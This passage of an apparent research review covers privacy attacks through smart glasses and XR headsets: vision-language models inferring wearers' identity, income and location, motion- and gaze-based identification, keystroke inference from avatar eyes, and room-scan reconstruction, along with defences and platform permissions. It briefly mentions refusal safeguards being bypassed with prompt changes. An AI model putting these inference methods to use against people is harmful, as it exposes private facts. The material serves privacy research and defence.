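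Identity is the more serious problem. After training, the best model ranked another clip by the same wearer first in 81% of searches and in the top five in 97%. It had learned from other people's videos, so an attacker doesn't need labelled footage of the victim. Without such training, searches for the same wearer were mostly close to chance, so the paper's abstract is wrong to suggest that untrained models recover identity and scene with 70–80% accuracy.

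The model may have matched clips by a kitchen or a sleeve rather than by anything about the wearer's body, because several of a person's Ego-Exo4D clips can come from one recording session and the Charades-Ego participants filmed at home. Either kind of match could link a wearer's anonymous clip to their named account, but it is unclear whether the attack would still work if the wearer changed clothes and went somewhere new.

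Outside footage improved the demographic guesses. In what Li and colleagues call a retrieval-augmented attack, the software finds the outside clips that best match the first-person video, guesses the gender, race or age of the person in each, and combines these guesses with the one from the original video. This raised the best gender score from 73% to 79% and the best race score from 72% to 76%. The attack often worked even when the search found the wrong person. The top result showed the wearer only half the time, but someone of the same gender 82% of the time.

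Combining several clips from the same wearer had mixed results. The largest VideoLLaMA2 model gained two points on gender but lost one on race and three on age. Adding clips doesn't help if a model misjudges the wearer's hands in the same way each time.

All these models date from before 2025, so a current model could probably score higher on gender and race.

### Income, occupation and other personal facts

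In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 videos that 58 people in China had posted online. They asked models to infer facts about each video's creator that an advertiser or insurer might want: gender, age, education, marital status, income, home district and occupation. Sixty people answered the same questions about ten videos each. Both models and people could answer "unknown".

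The researchers describe the models' ability as superhuman. This is true of some scores, but mainly because those scores exclude videos for which the models answered "unknown". With 15 frames per video, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right occupation in 68% of the videos it answered. It answered "unknown" for 57% of videos, so it was correct for roughly 29% of the whole set. The human judges, who always gave an occupation, were correct for about 30%.

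Qwen-VL-Max answered more often, so it is fairer to compare with the human judges. On full videos it beat them on gender (79% against 67%), location (37% against 31%) and occupation (35% against 30%). The judges did better on age, education and income, though both scored low on income (23% for the judges and 18% for Qwen, with six options to choose from).

A model that answers only when it is likely to be right can still be more useful to an attacker than a person who guesses every time. But several models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and their explanations were unreliable too. Models often cited mobile phones as evidence of where someone lived, yet accuracy on location rose by almost nine points when Zhang and colleagues hid the phones.

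Only 23% of the videos were first-person, so the scores don't apply directly to glasses. Average accuracy was 12% in videos where people were rarely visible and 39% in those where they were visible most of the time. That suggests models can infer less about wearers than about people who film themselves, at least for some facts. Hiding people in the videos reduced accuracy on age, gender and occupation, but had no significant effect on income, education, marital status or location. For these four, the models relied on the surroundings, which glasses record well.

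The order of events also mattered. Shuffling the frames cut one model's accuracy on marital status from 72% to 61%. In another case, a model was given a video of stone railings and reflections in water and inferred that a single female student had filmed it. It took the slow camera movement as feminine and the lack of company as a sign that she was single. Such an inference can harm people whether or not it is right, because a company may act on it.

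### Finding a place from a single picture

2026 models look most capable at identifying location. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) gave four models 500 street pictures from 18 European cities and asked for coordinates. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 500 metres in 40.2% of cases and within 100 kilometres in 87.2%. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 were 11.4% and 61.6%, so the risk depends heavily on which model an attacker picks.

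The pictures came from cameras on cars and were full of signs and buildings, which makes them easier to locate than pictures of a living room. They also belong to Cityscapes, a dataset researchers have used since 2016, so the models may have been trained on some of them. Gemini 3 Flash placed only 14.5% of 200 street pictures from around the world within 500 metres of their true location, compared with 41.6% of the European set. It still placed more than half of the worldwide pictures within ten kilometres.

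Removing the GPS coordinates from a file before posting it doesn't stop a model from inferring the location, because the visual evidence is still there (*GeoCloak*, 2026). *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes models that compare several possible locations and use web search to test them. Meta or Google may not need to infer the location, since the paired phone can supply it. The attack matters more when someone else gets hold of a clip, such as a contractor or a stalker who follows the wearer online.

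People who wear smart glasses also tend to take many pictures. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites research in which models built more detailed profiles by combining clues across images. Pictures of a street corner, a work badge and a school gate may each be harmless, but together they can reveal how the wearer spent the morning.

### What the defences hide, and what they cost

Blurring faces, as Meta does before human review, does little to protect a wearer whose face isn't in the picture. Blurring text also does little to prevent a model from guessing the location. When Jin and colleagues blurred all the text their software could find, the share of locations that Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed to within 500 metres fell only from 40.2% to 37.6%, because the model could still use buildings and roads.

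The paper's own system, VeilLens, uses a vision-language model to find details that give the location away, then replaces them with an image generator. It repeats the check and edits again if clues remain. The edits cut the success rate for identifying the location to 14.6% and changed about a fifth of the pixels. In a 25-person study, participants preferred the edited picture in 106 of 150 choices.

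That works well for holiday photos but much less well for an assistant, because the generator may replace a real street sign with an invented one, and a wearer who asks about the sign would get a wrong answer. In the experiments, VeilLens also sent the original picture to GPT-5 to find the clues, so an outside company still received it.

Wang and Zhang's EgoVeil masks what each wearer considers private, which varies a lot. Some participants wanted to hide the address labels on parcels, while others were happy to leave unopened parcels visible. A general-purpose model found only 8% of the regions that wearers wanted hidden. EgoVeil, which learns from a wearer's earlier choices, found 84%, but about four in ten of the regions it masked were ones the wearer had not marked.

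Masking made the videos only slightly less useful. On 150 questions about them, one model gave ten fewer correct answers and another gave five fewer. But EgoVeil is too slow to run live on glasses. Wang and Zhang also tested only whether it masked what wearers wanted masked, not whether it prevented inference attacks. Those can differ, because few people would think to mask their kitchen tiles, even if the tiles are what links their clips.

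Another option is to send less detail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, kept the picture on the glasses and sent only numbers computed from it, after a learned transformation had removed some private information. They measured how often a model could still recover private facts, and how often it could answer useful questions:

| What the glasses send | Private facts recovered | Useful questions answered |
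|---|---|---|
| Unprotected image data | 48% | 59% |
| Transformed data | 39% | 61% |
| Transformed data from a smaller picture, compressed (SAGE) | 35% | 52% |

The transformation barely reduces the usefulness of the answers. Shrinking the picture and compressing the data then lowered usefulness by nine points and raised privacy by less than five, a gain smaller than the variation in privacy scores between test runs. The smaller picture mainly helped with speed. Processing on a real pair of glasses took 9.7 seconds instead of 16, which is still a long wait before the server starts on an answer. After all these steps, a model could still recover more than a third of the private facts.

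Text summaries would remove much more. If the glasses wrote "made an omelette, then washed up" and deleted the video, an attacker would have no hands or tiles to match. The summary would still record the wearer's habits, and a detailed one might mention their age or a medicine on the counter. Summaries would also be much less useful than video. Nearly half of the questions in Wang and Zhang's test concerned details such as how many drinks were on a table or whether a laptop was open, and a short summary would omit most of these.

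Companies can also train models to refuse personal questions. Refusals don't alter the picture, so they make the model less useful only when it turns down a reasonable request, such as a lost tourist asking which street they are on. However, *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) cites research that got around such safeguards with simple changes to the prompt.

*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) proposes a more flexible rule. Its method changes the model's internal calculations so that the precision of the answer depends on the scene, with more detail for a public landmark than for a private home. This would help the tourist, but only a company that runs the model can enforce it. Li and colleagues ran the EgoPrivacy attacks with models that anyone can download, and an attacker who does the same can leave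 the restriction out.

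## Identifying people from head, hand and eye movement

In a shared virtual room, other people's headsets continuously receive measurements of the wearer's head and hands and use them to draw the wearer's avatar. The wearer can choose a robot avatar and an invented name, but the robot still moves the way the wearer does. Movement can be enough to identify one person among tens of thousands, though researchers have shown this only under favourable conditions. Most programs that do this are small classifiers that don't need generative AI.

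### How a program recognises a player

The best-known result comes from Beat Saber, a game in which players cut flying blocks with two virtual swords in time to music. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used 2.7 million recordings that 55,541 players had uploaded to a public leaderboard.

The headset and the two hand controllers each report a position as three numbers and an orientation as four, usually 60 to 144 times a second. For each of these 21 signals, the software computed the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation over the second before the sword hit a block and over the second after, which gave 210 features. Another 22 features described the block and the cut, so that the software could compare players who were doing the same thing.

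The classifier was a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. It was trained on five minutes of play per person. A single model for all the players would have needed almost four terabytes of memory, so the researchers trained ten models on about 5,500 players each, then ten more with the players regrouped. They added a few models to distinguish players whom the others confused. To identify someone, the models score a new recording against the players they were trained on, and the program names the player with the best combined score.

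The program identified the right player 48% of the time from two seconds of movement, 73% from ten seconds and 94% from 100 seconds. The training and test recordings came from separate sessions, almost always on different days.

The eight most useful features were proxies for height and arm length, which together were enough to distinguish about 4,000 people. Distinguishing more people than that depended on how they moved, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the information the models used.

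Beat Saber suits this method unusually well because thousands of people make the same cuts and regular players develop fixed habits. Accuracy was above 99.5% for players with at least 100 recordings and much lower for those with five or fewer. Every player tested was also in the set the classifier chose from. A classifier of this kind picks the closest match in that set even when the actual player is not in it.

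Many newer systems instead use similarity learning, which matches recordings much as the EgoPrivacy searches matched video clips. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) describes a system that can add new people without retraining, so an attacker would need only a reference recording of the target.

### Why the number of candidates matters

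Singling out one person among N equally likely candidates takes log2(N) bits of information, because each bit halves the pool. That is about 15.6 bits for 50,000 people and 4.1 bits for 17. A height estimate that puts a player in one of eight equally common groups gives three bits, which would cut 50,000 candidates to 6,250 but could identify one person among eight. The bits from independent clues can be added together, but height and arm length give less than the sum of their bits because tall people tend to have long arms.

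An accuracy figure therefore means little without the number of candidates. *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on XR motion privacy (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), compares two cases of 50% accuracy. With two candidates, 50% is no better than guessing, but with 55,000 it is far better, because a random guess would be right about 0.0018% of the time.

### Other days, other headsets, other apps

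The way people move varies from week to week. In *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied 183 people who had attended at least five of eight weekly VR classes, where they mostly talked in groups and built things. From about five minutes of movement, a model identified 72% of them when trained on other parts of the same sessions. When trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, it identified 49%.

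Identification accuracy fell slowly over time. A model trained on a single week of data ranked the right person above a randomly chosen classmate about 86% of the time after one week, and 74% after seven. Leaked movement data can therefore cause harm for much longer than a leaked password, since people can't simply change how they move. Miller and colleagues also found that short samples from several sessions identified people better than long samples from fewer sessions, which helps an attacker who meets the target only occasionally.

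A change of headset seems less of an obstacle. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier test of recognition across three headsets, with equal error rates between 1.4% and 7.8%. The equal error rate is the error at the setting where a system rejects the right person as often as it accepts a stranger. But the 41 people in that test all threw a ball, so the movement stayed the same while the hardware changed.

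Frizzo and colleagues compared eight types of model on data from 71 people who played the adventure game Half-Life: Alyx on two different days. Longer recordings made every model more accurate. The transformer, the design behind large language models, did worst, probably because 71 people provide too little data to train it.

A change of app is a much bigger obstacle to identification. Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, recorded 49 people in four games and a virtual conversation. They tested their similarity model on 17 of them. From short clips, it recognised people 83% of the time within an app and 18% of the time across apps. With ten minutes of movement, these figures rose to 100% and 31%. The 100% comes from a single sitting, so it doesn't show that the model would recognise the same people a month later.

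| Test | Candidates | Bits needed | Blind guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Saber, another session, 100 seconds (Nair and colleagues) | 55,541 | 15.8 | 0.002% | 94% |
| VR classes, same sessions, 5 minutes (Miller and colleagues) | 183 | 7.5 | 0.5% | 72% |
| VR classes, later weeks, 5 minutes (Miller and colleagues) | 183 | 7.5 | 0.5% | 49% |
| Same app, 10 minutes (Schach and colleagues) | 17 | 4.1 | 5.9% | 100% |
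| Different app, 10 minutes (Schach and colleagues) | 17 | 4.1 | 5.9% | 31% |

Across apps, the right person was among the model's top three of 17 candidates 56% of the time. Even if the model could narrow a pool of 50,000 people by the same proportion, about 8,800 would remain. This is weak evidence for a stranger's identity, but it might help someone who already suspects that two accounts belong to the same person. In the journal version of their study, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2026) call the present risk limited but expect it to grow rapidly as models get better at generalising. Accuracy also varied a lot between pairs of apps, passing 50% between two games with similarly free movement.

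Nearly all of this research uses headsets with hand controllers. Glasses without a display register head movement but usually not hand movement. In a 2016 test that Schach and colleagues cite, a system using Google Glass confirmed people's identity with 96% accuracy from the way they moved their heads to music. But confirming a claimed identity is easier than identifying one person among many, and there is little evidence that today's AI glasses could do the latter from head movement alone.

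### Eye movement as a signature

*Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024) uses eye recordings that Meta supplied from 9,202 people, mainly to study unlocking a headset. The wearer claims to be the owner and follows a jumping dot for 20 seconds, and the system accepts or rejects the claim. At a setting that would let in one stranger in 50,000, the best model wrongly rejected the owner 2.4% of the time.

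Identifying an unknown person is harder than verifying a claimed identity, because every extra candidate adds a chance of a false match. At one false match per 50,000 comparisons, a search through a million people would produce about 20 false matches. Lohr and colleagues confirmed that the size of the pool hardly affected verification but steadily reduced the accuracy of identification. They estimate that identification would be no better than chance in a pool of around 148,000 people.

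That estimate looks too reassuring because it extends a curve from pools of about 5,000 people, and the chosen type of curve has to reach zero somewhere. At the paper's own error rates, the model behind the estimate would match about three strangers in a search through 148,000 people. It would also match the right person about 29% of the time, and in those cases the search would narrow 148,000 people to about four.

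Much of the accuracy came from data that most apps don't need. The model worked best when it had both the line of sight for each eye and the line through the centres of the eyeball and the pupil. The angle between these lines differs from person to person. With the line of sight alone, a model rejected the owner 93% of the time at the strict setting, compared with 18% for a similar model that had both lines. An operating system that gives apps only the place where the wearer is looking therefore reveals much less, although this information could still help to tell a few people apart.

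### How an avatar's eyes gave away typing

*GAZEploit* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone watching an Apple Vision Pro wearer's avatar on a video call could often work out what the wearer was typing. The wearer can type by looking at a key on a floating keyboard and pinching two fingers together. On video calls, the wearer appears as a Persona, a lifelike avatar whose eyes copy the wearer's. The operating system processes the eye data itself and passes only the result to apps, which cannot read or control the keyboard, but the Persona still showed the wearer's eye movements to others on the call.

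The attack needed only a video of the avatar. Software estimated where the eyes were pointing, recognised the jumps and pauses typical of typing, and matched the pauses to the layout of a keyboard. It was trained on data from other people, so it needed no earlier recording of the victim.

Of the thirty people who took part in the tests, twenty-three joined a Zoom call from the headset and did ordinary tasks, such as writing messages, signing in to a test account and changing a passcode. The software had to find the typing among everything else they did, including playing a game and watching a few minutes of television.

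| What people typed | Right key on the first guess | Right key within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 92.1% |
| Passwords | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 86.1% |
| Passcodes | 59.1% | 73.0% |

These figures are for single keys. The passwords averaged about 12 characters, and if the errors were independent, all the characters in a password would be among the top five guesses only about 4% of the time. The paper's claim that the attack makes a password quick to crack holds only in those cases. The software guessed six-digit passcodes more easily, getting 8.3% right at the first attempt and 25% within 32 attempts, while a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Messages were easier to reconstruct because a dictionary could fill gaps. The software correctly found where 1,215 words began and ended, and identified 858 of them after about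 four attempts each.

The researchers reported the attack to Apple in April 2024, according to MacRumors (2024). Apple's security team reproduced it, and in July Apple released visionOS 1.3, which suspends the Persona while the virtual keyboard is active. SecurityWeek reports that Apple added the flaw to its published advisory on 5 September. *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw as medium severity, with a score of 5.3.

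The fix works because a suspended avatar has no moving eyes to watch, but other people on the call can't see the wearer's live expression while the wearer types. The rest of the time, the avatar's eyes still move, and an observer might notice, for example, which part of a shared page the wearer was paying attention to.

### Age, health, attention and emotion

Researchers can often make a program that recognises people guess something else by training it on different labels, such as genders instead of names. There is much less evidence for these guesses than for identification. Of the 62 papers on attacks that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 49 deal with recognition, eight with demographics, eight with health and physiology, and seven with mental states such as attention, stress and emotion, with some papers covering more than one. The review doesn't compare the papers' accuracy, so the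 counts reflect what researchers have studied more than how well the inferences work.

Age and other demographic facts are the best-supported inferences from movement. *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (2023) compared Beat Saber recordings with a survey of about 1,000 players, and simple models could infer more than 40 attributes from movement. The players reported these attributes themselves, though, and a model that beats chance across a group can still be wrong about many individuals. Age is probably easiest to guess at the extremes. A headset records height, which distinguishes most small children from adults but not a 30-year-old from a 45-year-old. Movement without height is a weaker clue. Nair and colleagues cite a 2016 study of eight people in which the movements of children and adults could be told apart 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

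**Health** inferences vary widely in quality. Heartbeat and breathing move the head slightly, which gives sensors a physical signal to measure. Diagnosis is much less direct. One paper in the review links older adults' head movements in VR to their cognitive function, but slow movements may also come from a stiff neck or an unfamiliar game.

**Attention** is easier to measure, at least in part, because an eye tracker records what a person looked at, though not what they thought about it. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light. In a 2019 VR driving experiment, Efe Bozkir and colleagues classified mental load with more than 80% accuracy, but they used pedal and steering wheel data as well as eye data.

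The evidence for inferring **emotion** is the weakest. *BehaVR* (2025) is the only one of the 62 attack papers that uses facial movement, and its aim is to identify people rather than infer their emotions. A face tracker can detect a smile, but the wearer may be happy, polite or embarrassed. The EU largely bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces.

### Who can get the data, and where a defence can act

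Ibragimov and colleagues describe three kinds of attacker, none of whom needs to break into a system. The first is the device maker, which receives the original data from every sensor and decides whether any protection is on, but is the easiest to hold to account. The second is a live observer, which may be an app that receives movement data through an official interface, or another user who records an avatar, as in the Vision Pro case. Live observers are hard to trace, but their data may be short or incomplete. The third is someone who later obtains existing recordings, such as a research dataset or the Beat Saber leaderboard, and who may be impossible to trace if anyone can download the recordings.

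| Where the defence acts | Example | Whom it can stop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sensors | Covering the eye cameras, or wearing shoes that change the walk | All three attackers | Discomfort and poorer tracking |
| Between the headset and its apps | Altering an avatar's movement before others see it | Live observers, and anyone who later gets their recordings | It has to work without noticeable delay, and the device maker keeps the original |
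| On stored recordings | Altering a dataset before release | Later holders | It does nothing about people who already have the original |

Only three of the 50 defence papers in the review describe defences that work before the sensors record anything, although only such defences can stop a device maker from collecting the data. This neglect is understandable, because few people would pay for a headset with good eye tracking and then cover the eye cameras.

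### What the defences cost

The simplest defence adds random errors, or noise, to the movement data, but independent errors are easy to average out. Suppose software shifts the recorded height of the head by a random amount in every frame, typically 5 cm. The average of n frames is then off by about 5/√n cm. At 90 frames a second, 100 seconds of play give 9,000 frames, and the error shrinks to half a millimetre. In experiments, recognition programs still identified people almost perfectly after researchers added noise, lowered the frame rate, rounded the numbers and removed some of the signals.

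Differential privacy limits how much a protected value can reveal. In the form that suits live data, a method M meets the standard with parameter ε if, for any two possible inputs x and y and any set of outputs S:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

With ε = 1, any reported height is at most 2.7 times as likely to come from one wearer as from another. Each report therefore reveals at most 1.44 of the 15.6 bits needed to identify one person among 50,000.

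Adding noise to protect privacy makes the data less precise. The usual method for a single number draws the noise from a distribution whose scale is the range of possible values divided by ε. For heights between 150 and 200 cm and ε = 1, the scale is 50 cm, and more than a third of wearers would get an avatar at least half a metre too tall or too short. A larger ε makes the avatar more believable but weakens the privacy guarantee. The ε values of separate reports also add up, so 90 reports a second at ε = 1 would total 90 after one second, which is no real protection. Software can avoid this for height by reusing one random offset, but a fixed offset would not hide movement, which consists of changes from frame to frame.

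The results are better when an app needs only one simple fact. In a 2019 test, Julian Steil and colleagues applied differential privacy to eye data from 20 people reading in VR. Models could no longer identify the readers or infer their gender, but could still tell what type of document they were reading. An app may need only the document type, though some readers would want to keep that private too.

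Learned anonymisation uses a neural network to change how a person moves while keeping what they do. A Beat Saber player would still hit the block, but with somebody else's swing. This can look far more natural than adding noise. In 2024 Nair and others reported a 182-person study in which their version, deep motion masking, was more usable and more private than earlier methods. But the network needs a lot of training data, and one trained on sword strokes may not be able to disguise a handshake.

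Withholding data avoids the need to disguise it. An app that only needs to know which button the wearer chose can receive that choice without the eye movements, as on the Vision Pro. Apps that need a continuous stream of gaze data can receive a coarser one. In 2021 Brendan David-John and colleagues combined such limits with altered gaze data and cut identification from as much as 85% to as little as 30%. This caused an error of up to 1.5 degrees in predicting where people would look, or about 2.6 cm at a distance of one metre. An error of that size hardly matters for deciding which part of a scene to draw sharply, but it could make small keys harder to select. Withholding gaze data is less useful if head and hand movements remain available, because an attacker can use those instead.

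### Attackers who adapt

A recognition program trained on normal movement will often fail on altered movement. An attacker who knows about the defence can train a new program on altered recordings, try to remove the noise, or switch to a signal that the defence does not alter. Ibragimov and colleagues report that attackers who adapt in these ways consistently do better than those who don't in studies that test both.

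Of the 50 defence papers, only 16 test attackers who adapt to the defence, and five of those also test attackers who are unaware of it. Another 26 test only unaware attackers, and eight test neither kind. The 26 may show little more than that a program does badly on data it was not trained for. A company that used one of these defences could not assume that the defence would work for long after becoming public.

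The tests are also small. Half of the defence papers involve 61 people or fewer, and identifying one person among 61 takes only 5.9 bits of information. A defence that fails in such a small pool might still protect someone among 50,000. Even within the same small pool, a defence that works against an attacker who is unaware of it might fail against one who adapts to it. Ibragimov and colleagues recommend reporting results for several pool sizes and say that only Lohr and colleagues have done so. This is slightly unfair to Miller and colleagues, who gave an estimate for 30 candidates alongside their result for 183.

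Comfort has had too little attention. Thirty of the defences act before the sensors or on the live stream, where the wearer would feel any delay or distortion, but only ten of those papers include a user study. *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy* (2026) argues for more. Measurements on stored recordings can show that a hand is two centimetres out of place, but finding out whether the wearer can still catch a ball requires a test with someone in the headset.

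## Room scans and the permissions that guard them

The spatial map that lets a headset place a virtual lamp on a real table also describes the wearer's home. Apple, Meta and Google all let apps access much of this map if the wearer gives permission. Software can usually tell a bedroom from an office from the shapes in the map, without colour or pictures.

### From points to labelled furniture

A map starts as a cloud of points. A device without a depth sensor can still calculate the distance to each one, because nearby things shift more than distant ones when the camera moves. Software finds the same detail, such as the corner of a picture frame, in two images from slightly different positions:

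distance = focal length × gap between camera positions ÷ shift in the image

With a focal length of 600 pixels, a gap of 6 cm and a shift of 18 pixels, the picture frame is 2 metres away. Software repeats this calculation for thousands of details. It gives each point three coordinates and often records which way the surface faces.

The points in a room scan are enough to work out a home's floor area, its ceiling height and how many rooms the wearer has walked through. Floor area, combined with local property prices, is a fair clue to income. Exact room measurements might also match a floor plan that an estate agent put online, which would give the address.

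The next step joins neighbouring points into triangles to form a mesh, a continuous surface covering everything in the room. The mesh shows the outlines of furniture, so a viewer could pick out a double bed, a cot or a treadmill.

A neural network can then put a box around each object and label it as a bed, desk or window. With these labels, an app can count the beds in a thousand homes without anyone looking at a mesh. *LocIn*, by Farrukh, Mohamed and colleagues, lists what such objects could suggest. The number of beds may indicate the size of the family, appliances may indicate income, and a wheelchair or handles near the toilet may indicate a disability. These guesses are less reliable than the labels, since a second bed may be for guests and a wheelchair may belong to a visiting parent.

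### Recognising a room by its shape

*Conservative Plane Releasing for Spatial Privacy Protection in Mixed Reality* (de Guzman, Thilakarathna and Seneviratne, 2020) tested whether an app could recognise a place from an earlier scan. It used scans of seven places, including an apartment, an office kitchen and a stairwell, made with Microsoft's HoloLens headset. The attacking app had a copy of all seven scans. Given a piece of one of them, it described the shape of the surface around many points, looked for similar shapes in its copies and chose the place with the best matches.

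With a piece of a scan 1.5 metres in radius, the attacker could identify the right place more than 90% of the time. Replacing the detailed surfaces with flat planes brought this below 70%, still far above the 14% expected from guessing among seven places. But the test pieces seem to have come from the same scans as the attacker's copies, so the results don't show how well the attack would work after furniture had been moved.

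Room recognition has since become an ordinary feature. Apple's *ARKit in visionOS* lists room tracking among the functions available to Vision Pro developers. Room tracking lets an app identify a specific room and behave differently there.

An attacker without an earlier scan can still work out what kind of room the wearer is in. In 2023, Farrukh and colleagues trained a network to identify the type of room from the objects and surfaces it finds in a scan. They tested it on a set of about 1,500 scans from an iPad with a depth sensor, another of about 5,000 from an iPad Pro, and their own scans from a HoloLens 2. Using only the points' coordinates, the network identified the right type 84.1% of the time on average. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time with the 13 types in the first set, and 11% with the nine in the second.

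A record of room types over several weeks would show when the wearer gets up, goes to work and goes to bed. This is a more realistic concern than the paper's example of a burglar who learns that the owner is at the office, because the burglar would also need other information, such as where the owner lives.

### Pictures rebuilt from points

Companies that store maps usually delete the original photographs and keep the points, partly for privacy. *Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions* (Pittaluga, Koppal and colleagues, 2019) showed that the points could be enough to rebuild the photographs. Each stored point can carry a colour and a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises the pattern of light and dark around the point. Devices use descriptors to recognise the same spot later.

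The attack chose a viewpoint and ran three neural networks in sequence. The first removed points that a wall or cupboard would hide from that viewpoint, the second painted a rough picture, and the third refined it. The viewpoint could be one that no camera had ever occupied, so an attacker could produce a virtual tour. The researchers measured how closely the rough pictures of unfamiliar rooms resembled real photographs, on a scale where 1 means identical:

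| What each point includes | Similarity to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Position, colour and descriptor | 0.59 |
| Position and colour | 0.55 |
| Position and descriptor | 0.54 |
| Position only | 0.20 |

Deleting four-fifths of the points lowered the best score only to 0.54. Deleting the colours alone also did little for privacy, because the third network filled in plausible ones. Removing both colours and descriptors, which left only positions, lowered the score much further, to 0.20. The paper says its method captures very fine details even from positions alone, which is hard to reconcile with that score. Indoor pictures often had blurry, wavy edges, so they would probably show a bookcase but not the titles of the books.

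This attack is mainly a concern with headset makers and mapping services, since they are the ones likely to store descriptors. Apple's list of what apps can receive includes planes and a mesh, but no descriptors.

Researchers responded by trying to hide the points. One method replaced each point with a line through it, which concealed where on the line the point was but still let a device find its own position. *Obfuscation Based Privacy Preserving Representations are Recoverable Using Neighborhood Information* (2024) showed that attackers could use neighbouring points to recover points hidden by such methods. It also warned against judging privacy by whether an object detector fails on the rebuilt pictures, because a person could often make out what the detector missed.

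Another approach trains a network to learn the room instead of storing points. Given a picture, the network returns the 3D coordinates of what the picture shows. *Seeing Through the Weights* (2026) recovered room geometry from such networks and used it to produce images. To train the part that produces the images, the researchers fed unrelated indoor photographs to networks that had learned known rooms and collected the coordinates they returned. Deleting the map therefore doesn't remove the room from a network that has learned it.

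### What the camera adds

A letter on a desk is too thin to show up in a mesh. De Guzman and colleagues point out that even a keyboard may disappear into the desk when software simplifies the surfaces. A camera image, however, shows the letter's printed text, and a vision-language model can read it, explain it and connect it with other things in view. The image may also show a name on a pharmacy label where the mesh contains only a box on a bedside table. An open laptop could reveal an employer's name, and a calendar could show which week the family will be away.

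How much a model can read depends partly on the camera. In a letter lying 50 cm away, a capital 3 mm high covers about a third of a degree. A headset camera with 1,280 pixels across an 80-degree view would capture that capital about five pixels high, which is hard to read. A 12-megapixel camera on AI glasses, with about 4,000 pixels across 100 degrees, would capture it about 14 pixels high, which is usually enough to read. The model could still read headings and parcel labels through the headset camera, and smaller text if the wearer leaned closer.

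Few studies seem to have directly tested what current models can learn from the papers and screens in people's homes. Research has concentrated on software that finds these objects in order to hide them. *VisGuardian* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists ID cards, signed documents, calendars, medicine, phones and laptops among the things such software should detect.

### What apps can get on three platforms

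In 2023, on the platforms that Farrukh and colleagues examined, apps with permission to use the camera also got access to the spatial map. The three main headset systems now separate access to the map from access to the camera. Their rules for the map are largely the same, allowing apps to have it if the wearer consents, but their rules for the camera differ.

Apple's visionOS has the strictest room-scan permissions. According to 9to5Mac's report on Apple's privacy overview, apps get no data about the surroundings by default. An app that takes over the whole view can ask the wearer for this data. If the wearer agrees, the app can build a mesh of the surroundings and recognise and locate objects, but only within five metres of the wearer. Wearers can review and change what sensor information they share with each app.

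Apple does not give ordinary apps the raw camera images. It has made an exception for business apps since 2024, under conditions set out in its *Building spatial experiences for business apps with enterprise APIs for visionOS*. Apple must approve the app, its licence expires unless the developer renews it, and the developer has to distribute the app privately, outside the public App Store. These rules cover even barcode reading. Road to VR's *Some of Vision Pro's Biggest New Development Features Are Restricted to Enterprise* reported in 2024 that developers needed at least 100 employees, but members of Apple's ordinary developer programme can now apply. In 2025 Apple also announced camera access for approved accessibility apps.

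**Meta's Horizon OS**, which runs on Quest headsets, also used to withhold camera images from apps. Apps could show the real room behind virtual objects, but the system added that picture and the app never received it. Android Central's *Android XR headsets will take a vital camera option from Android phones* attributes this to privacy. Developers objected because their apps could not recognise an object or read a sign. In March 2025 Meta gave them experimental access to the front cameras of the Quest 3 and 3S, and by the end of April it allowed apps in its store to use those cameras.

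The change let small developers build the kind of assistant that only Meta could offer before. It also lets any app with permission send pictures of the wearer's living room to whichever vision-language model its developer chooses. Meta can ban misuse in its developer terms, but it can't see what happens to a picture on someone else's server.

**Google's Android XR** handles camera access much as a phone does. Developer Antony Vitillo's blog, Skarred Ghost (2025), published Google's confirmation that apps can use the main outward-facing camera with the user's permission. An app that requests the "selfie" camera gets a video of the wearer's avatar instead of their face, according to UploadVR. Apps cannot access the headset's other cameras.

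Google's *Understand permissions for XR* describes two levels of permission for room data. The "coarse" level covers flat surfaces, object tracking and anchors, which keep virtual objects in place, and the "fine" level covers detailed depth. The distinction is useful, but it depends on developers requesting the coarse level. *Permissions*, from the game engine maker Unity, explains that an app can use the fine permission for features that need only the coarse one. The levels also separate data by precision rather than sensitivity, and identifying an object as a hospital bed can reveal more than thousands of depth measurements of a blank wall.

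| Platform | Without asking | With the wearer's permission | Raw outward camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple visionOS | No data about the surroundings | Planes, mesh, known objects and room tracking, within five metres | Approved business apps, plus approved accessibility apps |
| Meta Horizon OS, under its 2025 rules | The room as a backdrop, which the app itself cannot read | Room layout, mesh, furniture labels and depth, under a "spatial data" permission | Any app that gets a separate camera permission |
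| Android XR | No room data or camera images | Planes, tracked objects and anchors (coarse); depth (fine) | Any app that gets the usual Android camera permission |

Apple's rule gives the best protection against an app that reads the wearer's mail. It does much less to stop an app from identifying a room by its shape, since Farrukh and colleagues could recognise a bedroom without colour or camera images. The rule also prevents useful public apps from translating a menu or identifying a plant, because Apple withholds the camera images they would need.

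### The least an app needs to place an armchair

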